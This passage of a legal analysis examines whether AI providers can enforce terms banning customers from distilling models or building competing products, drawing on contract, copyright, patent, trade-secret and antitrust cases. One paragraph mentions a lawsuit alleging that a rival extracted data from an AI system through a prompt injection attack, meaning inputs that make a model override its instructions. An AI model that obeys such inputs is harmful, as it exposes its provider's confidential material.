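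Henderson and Lemley concede that courts may enforce some terms against users who actually agreed to them, especially in the Seventh Circuit, which decided *ProCD*. Even there, competition law sometimes prohibits a company from supplying a customer on the condition that the customer not compete, although the company could lawfully refuse to supply that customer. This objection would remain if every court followed *ProCD*.

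### The SAS dispute in America and Europe

The outcome can depend heavily on where the parties sue, as one long dispute shows. SAS Institute, an American company, sells statistical software. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of a cheap learning edition, whose licence allowed only non-production use and banned reverse engineering. It studied how the program behaved, without access to the source code, and wrote its own software that could run SAS customers' existing scripts.

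In the United States, the trial judge rejected SAS's copyright claim over the software but found that World Programming had breached the licence. A jury also found fraud and awarded about $26 million, which the court tripled to $79 million under a state law on unfair trade. The Fourth Circuit upheld the award in 2017. The case strongly supports the reply above, because SAS won damages from a rival that had imitated the unprotected behaviour of its product. But a provider suing for breach alone could not count on the unfair-trade law to triple its damages. The courts also refused at first to ban World Programming's sales, though they later barred it from taking new American customers until it paid.

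European law favoured World Programming. The EU's Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas behind it, and voids contract terms that take away this right. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright does not protect a program's functionality. It also held that a licensee may study the program for any purpose while doing what the licence allows. World Programming won in the English courts, and in 2018 the High Court refused to enforce the American award in England, partly because of the directive.

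The same protection may not cover a customer that distilled a model, even though it also imitates behaviour without seeing the original code. The directive protects someone with the right to use a copy of a program, and an API customer never gets a copy. An open-weight user gets a copy of the weights, but it is unclear whether weights count as a computer program. Recording a million answers and training on them may also go beyond studying the ideas behind a program.

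Another European ruling helps providers. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had copied flight data after accepting terms that banned it. The Court of Justice held that if the EU's Database Directive did not protect Ryanair's database, the directive's rights for users did not limit the contract. A European supplier can therefore be freer to set terms when it lacks intellectual property rights, though national contract law may still impose limits. Henderson and Lemley think the lack of such rights should have the opposite effect for an American supplier.

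### California's rule on restraints of trade

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based in California, so California law will probably govern many disputes over their terms. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. California courts apply it strictly in employment cases, so an engineer who promises not to join a competitor can normally ignore the promise. Read literally, the section would also void a competing-use clause.

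The California Supreme Court rejected the literal reading for dealings between businesses in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020). Ixchel, a small biotechnology company, was developing a drug with a partner, Forward Pharma. Forward then agreed to stop the work as part of a patent settlement with Biogen. Ixchel sued Biogen, arguing that this promise was void. The court held that a rule of reason applies to restraints on business operations and commercial dealings. Under that test, a judge asks whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps.

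A provider would argue that its clause protects the investment in its model and leaves the customer free to build the same product with another provider's model. Both arguments are reasonable when customers can choose among several suppliers of similar quality, but they weaken as the provider becomes dominant, because a ban on using the only adequate model comes close to a ban on entering the business. A ban on training rival models is also easier to justify than a ban on building any competing product, since a customer can build a coding assistant, for example, without copying the provider's research.

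### Trade secrets and computer-access law

A provider might also claim that the customer took its trade secrets. The provider's weights and training methods can qualify as trade secrets because they are valuable and it keeps them secret. But a customer that distills a model sees only answers the provider chose to send, and trade secret law permits reverse engineering of a product that someone obtained fairly.

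The provider has a stronger case if the customer lied to get access. Trade secret law forbids acquiring a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. At least one federal appeals court has held that using bots to gather more public data than would be feasible without them can also qualify. The provider would still have to persuade a court that a large collection of a model's answers amounts to the secrets behind them. According to Variant, no court has accepted that argument.

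The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, has a similar limit. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not break this law merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer that trains a rival model is therefore probably not liable under the Act. A customer that returns under a false name after the provider bans it is more likely to be liable. Even then, the provider must prove a loss of at least $5,000, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating the intrusion counts.

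These claims depend mainly on how someone gained access to the model. They fit the fraudulent accounts Anthropic describes better than they fit a customer that used its own name, paid its bills and built something the provider dislikes. Many of the companies accused of fraud are in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

The closest American case of a rival product built from a supplier's material is *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. ROSS, a start-up that wanted to build a competing search engine, bought training questions and answers called "Bulk Memos" from a third party that had used Westlaw headnotes to write them (Sullivan and Seibel, 2025).

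In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, the ABA Journal reported. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he inferred copying partly because the memos resembled the headnotes more than they resembled the judgments. He also rejected ROSS's fair use defence. This was the first time an American court had ruled on that defence for AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

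ROSS asked the Third Circuit to decide whether a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's holding can be copyrighted at all, and whether fair use covered internal training that led only to non-infringing results, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that ROSS conceded at the hearing that its product and Westlaw were, at some level, the same to a user. The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect parties in generative AI cases to test its reasoning soon.

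The ruling gives a provider limited support, even though ROSS lost after using a supplier's work to compete with that supplier. Thomson Reuters won on copyright in text that human editors had written, and a model's answers have no human author. According to the Monash Lens legal commentary *AI distillation and the law*, distillation copies behaviour rather than protected text. Copyright also let Thomson Reuters sue ROSS, although ROSS had bought the memos from someone else. A provider with only contractual rights could have pursued only the seller.

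### Lawsuits so far

AI providers have publicly accused rivals of distillation, but no known lawsuits have followed. According to Vanderbilt Law School, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms of use by harvesting OpenAI's outputs to train DeepSeek's models. Gizmodo observes that Anthropic's accusations of distillation against Chinese laboratories allege a breach of its terms but nothing definitively illegal. Instead of suing, the three largest American providers have begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

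The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that the clauses are unenforceable. About half the AI contracts that Newman and Sawicki studied require arbitration, so a dispute could have ended in private. The most obvious defendants are abroad. Providers also have a reason to avoid a test case against an American customer, because after a loss every other customer would know it could ignore the clause.

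Smaller companies have sued over related conduct. On February 26, 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company, alleging that it extracted data from OpenEvidence's AI system through a "prompt injection attack", meaning inputs written to make a model override its instructions. The complaint includes trade secret and contract claims. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law treats the case as an early test of whether extracting data from a generative model counts as lawful reverse engineering. The case concerns a model's hidden material more than its ordinary answers, so a win for OpenEvidence would not settle whether customers may train on the answers they paid for.

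*Fastcase v. Alexi*, filed in November 2025, is closer to a competing-use claim. Fastcase licensed its legal research database to Alexi in 2021 and now says that Alexi used it to train and run a commercial AI product. According to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, Fastcase alleges in its complaint that the licence barred Alexi from building a rival service, and asks the court to order the destruction of trained data and model weights. Alexi denies any breach. The law firm Proskauer reports that in December 2025, after Fastcase had ended the licence, Alexi asked the court to preserve its access while the case continued. Proskauer thinks the result may depend on how the court reads broad terms in the licence such as "training" and "internal research".

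An order to destroy the weights would be a far heavier penalty than a year's fees and would greatly raise L, the customer's expected loss. But Fastcase is relying on a signed licence for a curated database, so the case won't show how a court would treat an API's standard terms. Nor will a suit by the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body for in-house lawyers. The association accuses a competitor of training an AI tool on the association's proprietary materials, according to Law360's *In-House Atty Org. Says Rival Ripped Off Data For AI Tool*.

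### The three test customers in court

The legal-software firm has the best defence. A claim over its classifier would be about copying outputs, and each output is a label such as "lease" or "loan", which nobody could own. In New York, the firm could argue that *Genius* defeats the claim. In Chicago, it would probably have to keep its promise, if the contract covers the classifier at all. But the provider would struggle to prove a loss beyond the fees for requests that the firm no longer sends. For 50,000 short requests, those fees may have been only a few hundred dollars, less than the provider would spend on the first week of the lawsuit.

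A provider with a clause like Anthropic's could use the coding-tool firm's own advertising to prove that the firm breached it. Preemption would help the firm little, because the clause bans a competing product even if the firm copies nothing. Section 16600 would help the firm more, especially if the provider dominates the market.

The firm could also argue that the provider waived its rights by accepting the firm's money for years while knowing what the firm sold. The data company hiQ argued waiver when LinkedIn sued it for scraping. The judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms but left waiver for trial. The parties settled in December 2022, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Most business contracts say that delay does not waive a right, which weakens the argument but does not always defeat it.

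A provider would most want to sue the new laboratory. A ban on developing competing models covers the laboratory's conduct, and a judge might well see protecting the provider's research as a legitimate aim, but choosing a remedy would be difficult. If the provider's model fixed 300 bugs in the training code, it isn't clear how much of the finished model's success is due to those repairs, or why a court should order the laboratory to destroy weights that weren't trained on the provider's text. The provider could probably win a declaration that the laboratory broke its promise, an order to stop using the service, and damages up to the cap. If the laboratory had used the same model through a reseller without accepting the provider's terms, the provider might have no contract to enforce against it.

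## Field-of-use limits in technology licences

Unlike a provider that relies on contract alone, patent and copyright owners can sue people who never accepted their terms. They have long used this power to control what licensees do with their technology. If a ban on building competing models counts as this kind of restriction, the provider's right to forbid the use (premise 1) rests on patent or copyright law as well as the customer's promise.

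### How the limit works

A field-of-use limit is a licence term that permits the use of protected technology only for certain purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026) describe those purposes as technical fields of application, product markets or industrial sectors. For example, the owner of a moulding technology that suits many plastic products may license a company to make only bottles, but as many as it likes. A cap on the number of bottles would be an output restriction, and a rule limiting sales to certain dairies would be a customer restriction. European competition law often treats both more severely than field-of-use limits.

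The usual defence of these limits is that they lead owners to license more widely. Suppose the owner of the moulding technology earns $5 million a year by making car parts with it, and a bottle maker offers $1 million a year for a licence. If the bottle maker could also make car parts, it would take $2 million a year of the owner's profit. The owner would lose $1 million a year overall by granting an unlimited licence, so it would refuse or ask for a much higher fee. With a licence for bottles only, the owner gains $1 million a year and the bottle maker gets the technology.

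Buyers of car parts are no worse off in this example, because the owner would not have granted a licence without the limit. But if the owner would have licensed the technology for car parts anyway, the limit removes a competitor without benefiting the public. Much of the law on these limits therefore depends on a guess about what the owner would have done without them.

### The cinema amplifiers

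The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Elec. Co.* (1938). Several companies had pooled their patents on amplifiers that could be used in both cinemas and home radios. The pool gave Western Electric and a related company exclusive licences for the commercial field, which included cinema sound. It also licensed about fifty manufacturers for home and amateur radio. One of them, American Transformer, made amplifiers and sold them to General Talking Pictures for use in cinemas, although both companies knew the licence did not allow this.

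Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the majority, held that the patent owners could lawfully limit a licensee to one field. American Transformer had no licence outside that field, so it infringed the patents by making and selling the amplifiers. General Talking Pictures infringed too, because it bought and used them knowing that the sale was outside the licence. The patent owners could therefore sue the buyer for infringement even though it had never signed their licence and so could not be sued for breach of contract.

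Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Justice Stanley Reed. He noted that the amplifiers were a standard type usable in many fields, and that General Talking Pictures owned them. It had also bought the vacuum tubes they needed from retailers that the patent owners had authorised. In Black's view, a patent owner loses its patent rights over an article once someone buys it, whatever the buyer and seller intended. The U.S. Supreme Court majority avoided most of this objection by treating the sale as unauthorised. It declined to decide whether a patent owner could restrict an amplifier that a licensee had sold lawfully.

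### American and European guidance

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law in the United States, issued their current guidelines on intellectual property licences in January 2017. The Department of Justice's *2017 Update of the Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2017) says that the agencies do not presume that intellectual property creates market power and that they consider licensing generally good for competition. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ/FTC Issue Final Revised Antitrust-Intellectual Property Licensing Guidelines* (2017) notes that these principles date from the first version of the guidelines in 1995. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ and FTC Issue Updated Antitrust Guidelines* explains that the agencies also accept that a unilateral refusal to license generally does not break antitrust law.

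The guidelines illustrate field-of-use limits with an invented company that licenses its inventory software to some customers for use only in hospitals and to others for use only in group medical practices. The agencies see no harm to competition, partly because the licensees would not have competed with the company or with one another without the licences. The licences also leave customers free to develop or sell other software, including rival inventory programs, and this condition matters for AI providers that restrict what customers build.

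The guidelines state enforcement policy and do not bind courts, but they appear to remain in force. The law firm Cadwalader calls them "still current" and notes that officials in the first Trump administration decided not to reopen them. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing separate guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the previous administration had withdrawn. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the agencies asked for comments on joint licensing and conditional dealing, so the replacement could affect AI contracts.

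The European Commission adopted a revised regulation and guidelines on technology licensing on April 16, 2026, to replace those of 2014 (*Technology licensing agreements*, 2026). The new regulation, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), took effect on May 1 and runs until April 30, 2038. Licences that met the old rules but not the new ones have until April 30, 2027, to comply.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits meet four conditions. The EU's technology transfer regulation exempts whole categories of technology licences, so the parties don't have to prove those benefits each time. Field-of-use limits qualify if the parties stay below certain market shares. If the licensor and licensee compete, their combined share must not exceed 20% of any relevant market. If they do not compete,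 neither may exceed 30%.

The largest AI companies could easily exceed these limits. Claude Code and Cursor, for example, together held about 47% of the market for AI coding tools in early 2026. If the regulation covered a licence from Anthropic to Cursor and the European shares were similar, their combined share would have been far above the 20% limit. A licence that starts below the limit keeps the exemption for three calendar years after the year in which the parties first exceed it.

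A licence is not presumed unlawful just because the parties' market share exceeds the limit. The European Commission assesses each such licence individually. When the parties compete, its main concern is that the licensee will stop competing outside the licensed field. It is less concerned when they do not compete, because it thinks a field-of-use restriction usually encourages the owner to license. A supplier that later enters its licensee's market, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, becomes a competitor for the purpose of the 20% market-share limit. But the shorter list of severe restrictions for non-competitors continues to apply unless the parties materially amend the licence.

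### Promises not to compete

A field-of-use limit leaves the licensee free to use other technology as it likes. Courts have been much more hostile to promises not to compete, which restrain the licensee even when it uses none of the owner's technology.

Lasercomb, an American company, sold software for designing the steel cutting tools that stamp out cardboard boxes. Its standard 99-year licence forbade customers to write or sell any software of that kind. One customer, Holliday Steel, bypassed the copy protection and sold a program copied from Lasercomb's. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce Lasercomb's copyright because the company had misused it to try to suppress independent programs that the copyright did not cover. The defendants could rely on this defence, known as copyright misuse, although they had not signed the licence that contained the ban.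 Lasercomb kept its separate fraud claim, and it could enforce the copyright again once it had ended the misuse and its effects.

Misuse can also defeat a restriction that looks more like a field-of-use limit. In *Alcatel v. DGI*, a Fifth Circuit case that Henderson and Lemley discuss, the owner of telephone-switch software licensed it only for use with its own equipment. DGI made compatible electronic cards and copied the software to get them to work. The court found misuse because the restriction gave the owner control over cards in which it had no copyright.

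The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, was more generous to the owner in *Apple v. Psystar* (2011). Apple licensed its Mac operating system only for use on Apple computers, and Psystar sold other computers with the system installed. The court rejected Psystar's misuse defence because Apple's licence left Psystar free to write or sell a different operating system. A provider would cite this case to defend a ban on using its model to build competing products.

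EU rules make a similar distinction. The exemption does not cover a term that stops a licensee from using its own technology. Nor does it cover a ban on the licensee's own research, unless the ban is indispensable to keep the licensor's know-how secret. Such a term removes the exemption from the whole licence if the parties are competitors, but only from the term if they are not. The European Commission thinks a ban on independent research is unlikely to be lawful when few technologies are available and the licensee has the skills and assets to develop another. A new AI laboratory with experienced researchers and its own computing power would fit that description well.

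OpenAI's and Google's clauses differ from Lasercomb's because they restrict only what a customer does with the provider's service or its outputs. A laboratory can build a competing model as long as it doesn't use the provider's model to do so. This distinction may matter less in practice when an AI model is useful for almost every kind of office work. Lasercomb's customers could have written a rival program without using Lasercomb's software, but a laboratory whose engineers use one provider's model for coding, email and meeting notes would have to avoid using it for any of these tasks on the competing project.

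The laboratory could switch to another provider's model for that project, but the three largest providers, with about 88% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, all have similar bans. Under EU rules, the European Commission can adopt a regulation withdrawing the exemption from all licences with similar restrictions if those licences cover more than half of a market. It is not obliged to do so, and it would first have to find that the exemption covers API contracts.

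### Products already sold

Brandeis left open whether a patent owner can restrict a product after an authorised sale. It is now clear in American patent law that the owner cannot use its patent to do so, because the first authorised sale ends its patent rights in that item. This rule is known as patent exhaustion.

*Quanta v. LG* (2008) concerned chips that Intel made and sold under a licence to LG's patents. Intel had agreed to tell its customers that the licence did not cover combining the chips with other companies' parts. Quanta, a computer maker, bought chips from Intel and combined them with such parts anyway. The Supreme Court held that LG could not sue Quanta for patent infringement, because the licence allowed Intel to sell the chips to Quanta and the sale exhausted LG's patent rights in them.

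*Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) removed most of the remaining doubt about whether a patent holder can use its patent to restrict a product after selling it. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use each one once and return it only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. The Court held that Lexmark's patent rights ended when it sold the cartridges, even though the restriction was clear and the customers had agreed to it. Lexmark could still sue those customers for breach of contract, but not Impression Products, which had no contract with it.

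The Court reconciled this rule with *General Talking Pictures* by asking whether the first sale was authorised. American Transformer had no right to sell amplifiers for cinemas, so the sale did not exhaust the patent rights. If it had sold an amplifier for home use and the buyer had later taken it to a cinema, the patent owner would have had no patent claim. A patent owner can therefore control which products a licensee makes and sells, but not what happens to a product after a lawful sale. Europe has a comparable rule. According to the European Commission, once an owner has put a product on the market in the European Economic Area, or agreed to its sale there, it generally cannot use intellectual property rights to control resale.

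### Exceeding a licence and breaking a promise

Copyright law also distinguishes between acting outside a licence and breaking a promise while still licensed. This distinction decided *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's terms of use banned such programs. Blizzard argued that players who ran Glider lost their licence, so every copy of the game their computers loaded into memory infringed its copyright. It argued that MDY was therefore liable for helping them infringe.

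The Ninth Circuit disagreed. To prove infringement, a copyright owner must show that the licensee exceeded the licence and violated one of the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to copy or adapt the work. A player who altered the game's code without permission might meet both requirements, but one who used Glider broke a rule about how to play without copying or adapting anything the licence otherwise protected. The ban was therefore a covenant, or promise, and Blizzard could sue over a breach in contract but not for copyright infringement. The judges worried that otherwise any software company could turn behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by banning it in the licence terms. MDY still lost on one claim under a separate law against circumventing technical protections.

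Clear drafting can help an owner meet the first requirement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist released model-railway software under an open-source licence that let people copy and modify it "provided that" they credited the authors and recorded their changes. A company copied parts of the software without doing this. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, treated these terms as conditions of the permission to copy, so the company could be liable for infringement. But *MDY*'s second requirement is that the forbidden conduct involve something that copyright covers, and an AI provider can't meet it by writing "provided that" before a ban on competition.

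### Whether "do not build competing models" is a field-of-use limit

There is an economic argument for treating a ban on using a model to build competing models as a field-of-use limit. The provider has developed a technology that is useful in thousands of markets and wants to keep one of them, the development of frontier models, for itself. If it couldn't exclude competitors from that market, it might sell access to fewer customers or charge more. The patent pool was in a similar position when it kept cinema amplifiers for one group of licensees and let about fifty manufacturers supply homes. The customer also remains free to build a competing model with other tools, which Lasercomb's customers could not do.

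Meta's experience casts some doubt on the claim that providers need the limit. Its Llama 2 licence banned using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. By July 2024 the Llama 3.1 licence had dropped the ban, Henderson and Lemley note, but it required new models derived from Llama to put "Llama" at the start of their names. Meta kept releasing open models without the ban. A company that depends on API sales has more to lose from a rival than Meta did, so it may need the limit more. But providers have offered little public evidence of how much they would restrict access without it.

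The word "competing" also defines a field poorly because its meaning changes with the provider's product range, whereas "amplifiers for cinemas" meant the same thing whatever else Western Electric sold. The European Commission is less likely to suspect companies of dividing up markets if a licence defines the field by the product's objective technical characteristics. A ban on training general-purpose language models would come closer to that standard than Anthropic's ban on any competing product. OpenAI's exception for document classifiers defines its subject fairly clearly, but it also requires customers to keep the classifiers in-house. In a technology licence, the Commission would call that requirement a captive use restriction, and would be more willing to accept it if OpenAI sold such classifiers itself.

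A more basic objection is that API customers may not need a licence to the model's technology, because they own the outputs they receive and never get a copy of the model. A ban on what the coding-tool firm does with code it has received looks more like Lexmark's attempt to control cartridges it had already sold than the limit on American Transformer's manufacturing.

A patent on the method that produced an output would probably not cover the output. *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) concerned patented methods of screening chemicals for possible drugs. American law lets the owner of a patented manufacturing process sue over products made with it abroad and then imported. The Federal Circuit held that neither the information from the screening nor a drug identified with its help was such a product. A model's suggestions for improving a rival's training code are also information, so the same reasoning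 would make it hard to treat the rival's model as a product of the provider's patented method.

The provider can reply that every request still relies on its software and patents, and American patent law partly supports this reply. In *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011), a telephone company ran a billing system partly on its own computers, and customers sent queries to it. The Federal Circuit held that a customer could "use" the whole patented system by putting it to work and benefiting from the result, even without possessing the company's computers. An API customer might likewise use a patented AI system each time it sends a request. If the customer's licence excluded only building competing models, requests made for that purpose would be unlicensed, as the cinema amplifiers were.

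The reply works only if the provider has a valid patent that covers the system the customer uses, and many of the techniques behind language models are public. Copyright adds little because the provider's own computers make the copies of its software. The claim could also depend on when the customer forms the forbidden purpose. A laboratory that asks for help with its training code already has that purpose when it sends the request, but a company that collects answers for its help desk and decides a year later to train a model on them was within the licence when it used the system. Google's clause, which restricts use of the service, therefore fits a patent licence better than OpenAI's restriction on output does. Even a successful patent claim might bring only a reasonable fee for the unlicensed requests. If the rival model itself used a patented design, the provider could sue over that without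 needing a competing-use clause.

EU law raises a similar difficulty. The 2026 regulation covers licences of patents, secret know-how or software copyright that let a company produce goods or services. A licensee that builds licensed software into its own product can qualify, which would help the coding-tool firm qualify if API access counted as a licence. The new laboratory, however, uses the model as a research tool, and the European Commission generally assesses licences for such tools under its rules on research agreements. If API access is just an ordinary supply of a service, the rules on supply agreements may apply instead.

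For most API customers, then, a competing-use clause has the same economic purpose as a field-of-use limit but is legally a promise. A customer that breaks it is in much the same position as a player who used Glider. The provider may have a contract claim and can close the account, but it probably can't treat the customer as an infringer.

### Open-weight licences

Running an open-weight model requires copying the weights. If copyright or a patent covers what the user copies or runs, the user needs permission, which the developer can limit to certain uses. A field-of-use limit fits this arrangement much better than it fits API access.

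Several developers have used such limits. According to Henderson and Lemley, Stability AI's licence for its image model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium forbade using the model or its outputs to create or improve any other foundational generative model. The rules for Aya Expanse, an open-weight model from Cohere's research group, banned generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, including to train or improve other models. The meaning of these bans is more stable than that of a ban on "competing" products, because it does not depend on what Stability AI or Cohere sells next.

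Suppose a laboratory downloads a model with a licence like Stability AI's and runs it to produce a million training examples, a purpose the licence forbids. Running the model copies its weights into the laboratory's computer memory. If copyright protects the weights and the licence makes the purpose a condition, both of *MDY*'s requirements could be met. A second laboratory that finds the examples online and trains on them has not copied the weights, so the developer would have no infringement claim against it over them. As with an API, the developer can control use of the model more easily than use of its outputs.

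The copyright claim fails if, as Henderson and Lemley argue, weights have no copyright. A patent could still help the provider, because anyone running the model on their own computer would be directly carrying out any patented method. The user could raise patent exhaustion as a defence. In *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013), the Federal Circuit held that a company exhausts its patent rights in a product even when it gives the product away. But in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a farmer who bought patented seeds could not grow new generations of them without permission, because exhaustion covers only the item sold, not new copies. A court would have to decide which case is closer to that of a free download that people copy again every time they install it.

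Open-weight models are also distributed in ways that weaken the developer's contract. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly upload copies with the licence altered or missing, and that some websites let visitors use a model without agreeing to any terms. If the developer had a valid copyright or patent, it would not need these users' agreement to restrict them, because they would have no permission to use the model without a licence.

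## When US antitrust law makes a monopolist supply its rivals

A provider whose competing-use clause is unenforceable can still close a customer's account, unless a law requires it to keep supplying that customer (premise 2). In the United States, that duty would most likely come from Section 2 of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which forbids a firm to monopolise a market or attempt to. Courts have used it to make a firm supply a rival in only a few cases, and the Supreme Court has discouraged further rulings of this kind since 2004.

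### Choosing customers and proving a monopoly

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a private business's right to decide for itself whom it will deal with, as long as it has no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly.

Having a monopoly is not illegal in itself. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*, 2004), Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices for a while encourages firms to take risks and innovate. A plaintiff therefore has to prove that the firm has monopoly power and gained or kept it through anticompetitive conduct.

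To prove monopoly power, a plaintiff normally starts by defining the market, meaning the product and its reasonable substitutes. Economists often imagine that one company sells a whole group of products and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by 5%. If one company sold every frontier model and kept 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running the models, a 5% increase would be profitable unless it drove away more than about 7.7% of sales (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60)). If more than that share of sales would shift to cheaper open-weight models, those models belong in the market too.

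Lawyers would argue at length about how to define the market for AI. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) points out that a foundation model can be an input for many industries while also competing with applications that depend on it. A plaintiff might propose a market for all business API access, for frontier models only, or for models that write code.

The plaintiff must then show that the provider dominates this market. Antitrust lawyer John Taladay writes in Competition Policy International's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023) that American courts typically look for a share above 70% and almost never find monopoly power below 50%. Anthropic's estimated 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025 would fall short. A plaintiff could instead allege attempted monopolisation, which requires only a dangerous probability of the firm gaining a monopoly, but this is also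 hard to show against a firm with two strong competitors. Even a very high share may not be enough if other companies can expand quickly when the leader raises its price.

### Railways, power lines and telephones

The first exception to the right to choose customers involved a group of companies. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), several railways jointly controlled the facilities for carrying trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court let the group continue if it either admitted other railways or charged them fees that put them on nearly equal terms with its members.

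Scalia later distinguished this case because it concerned joint action, which he considered a greater threat to competition and easier to remedy. A court can order a group to admit an outsider on its existing terms without setting a price itself. The case would therefore be relevant if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to refuse the same customer, though their similar usage terms do not prove an agreement.

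In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court required a single company to supply its rivals. Otter Tail sold electricity to consumers in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its contracts with some towns expired, residents voted to set up municipal systems, which needed to buy power wholesale. Otter Tail refused to sell to Elbow Lake and Hankinson, or to carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, and Hankinson eventually renewed Otter Tail's contract.

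Otter Tail argued that without these tactics more towns would leave and the company would decline. The Court answered, by four votes to three, that under the Sherman Act a company is expected to protect itself through better service, lower costs and greater efficiency. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, would have left the matter to the federal power regulator. The judgment against Otter Tail, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, allowed the company to insist on compensatory rates, so it did not have to supply the towns at a loss.

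The best-known test comes from a dispute over telephones. MCI had built a long-distance network, but its customers' calls had to begin and end on local lines, most of which AT&T owned. AT&T refused to give MCI adequate connections. In the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), AT&T appealed against a judgment of $1.8 billion. The court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that AT&T had broken the law by denying these connections. It set out four things a plaintiff must prove:

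1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

In its summary of the case, Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup* also states the final requirement as the lack of a legitimate business reason for the refusal. That version would help an AI provider that could easily supply a rival but has a good reason not to.

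### The Aspen ski ticket

The U.S. Supreme Court's leading case on ending an existing relationship with a rival is *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Aspen Skiing Co. (Ski Co.) owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years visitors could buy a six-day ticket that worked on all four, and the companies divided the revenue according to how many skiers used each mountain. Ski Co. then insisted on giving Highlands a fixed percentage of the revenue, offered a lower percentage the next year, and ended the joint ticket when Highlands refused.

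Highlands tried to put together a replacement by offering to buy Ski Co.'s daily tickets at full retail price, but Ski Co. refused. Ski Co. also refused to accept vouchers that Highlands gave skiers, though it could have exchanged them for cash. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Court upheld a jury verdict for Highlands because Ski Co. had turned away paying customers without offering any efficiency reason, and the jury could conclude that it had given up immediate profit to weaken a competitor.

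The Court affirmed on this evidence without deciding whether the joint ticket was an essential facility, although the appeals court had relied partly on that theory. A cut-off customer can therefore make a separate argument under *Aspen Skiing*, based on the supplier's motive and past conduct rather than on whether the customer can survive without the product.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about when a monopolist can use its patents to justify refusing to supply rivals. Kodak stopped selling photocopier parts to independent repair companies, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* (2008), the court presumed that wanting to exclude others from patented work was a valid business reason, but let the jury find that Kodak had used its patents as a pretext. In a similar case about Xerox, the Federal Circuit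 declined to follow this approach and held that a patent owner may refuse to sell patented parts unless there is illegal tying, fraud in obtaining the patent or sham litigation. The Xerox ruling would be more favorable to an AI provider with relevant patents.

### How *Trinko* and *linkLine* narrowed the exceptions

*Trinko* concerned a duty that Congress had created. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to share parts of its network with new competitors. Verizon failed to fill some of the competitors' orders, and it paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought its local service from AT&T then sued Verizon for monopolisation.

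The Court rejected the claim and gave three reasons for caution. Forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing in valuable facilities. It turns judges into central planners who must set prices and other terms. And it makes competitors negotiate with each other, which can lead to collusion.

The Court also described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished Verizon's position. Ski Co. had once cooperated voluntarily, so its change of mind was evidence of its motive, while Verizon had shared its network only because the law required it. Ski Co. had also refused to sell its rival tickets that it already sold to the public. Verizon did not otherwise sell the network parts that competitors wanted, and it had to design new systems to provide them.

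API access is much closer to the ski ticket in this respect, because the provider already sells it to anyone with a credit card. A rival that wanted the model's weights, or a model the provider used only internally, would be in the same position as Verizon's competitors.

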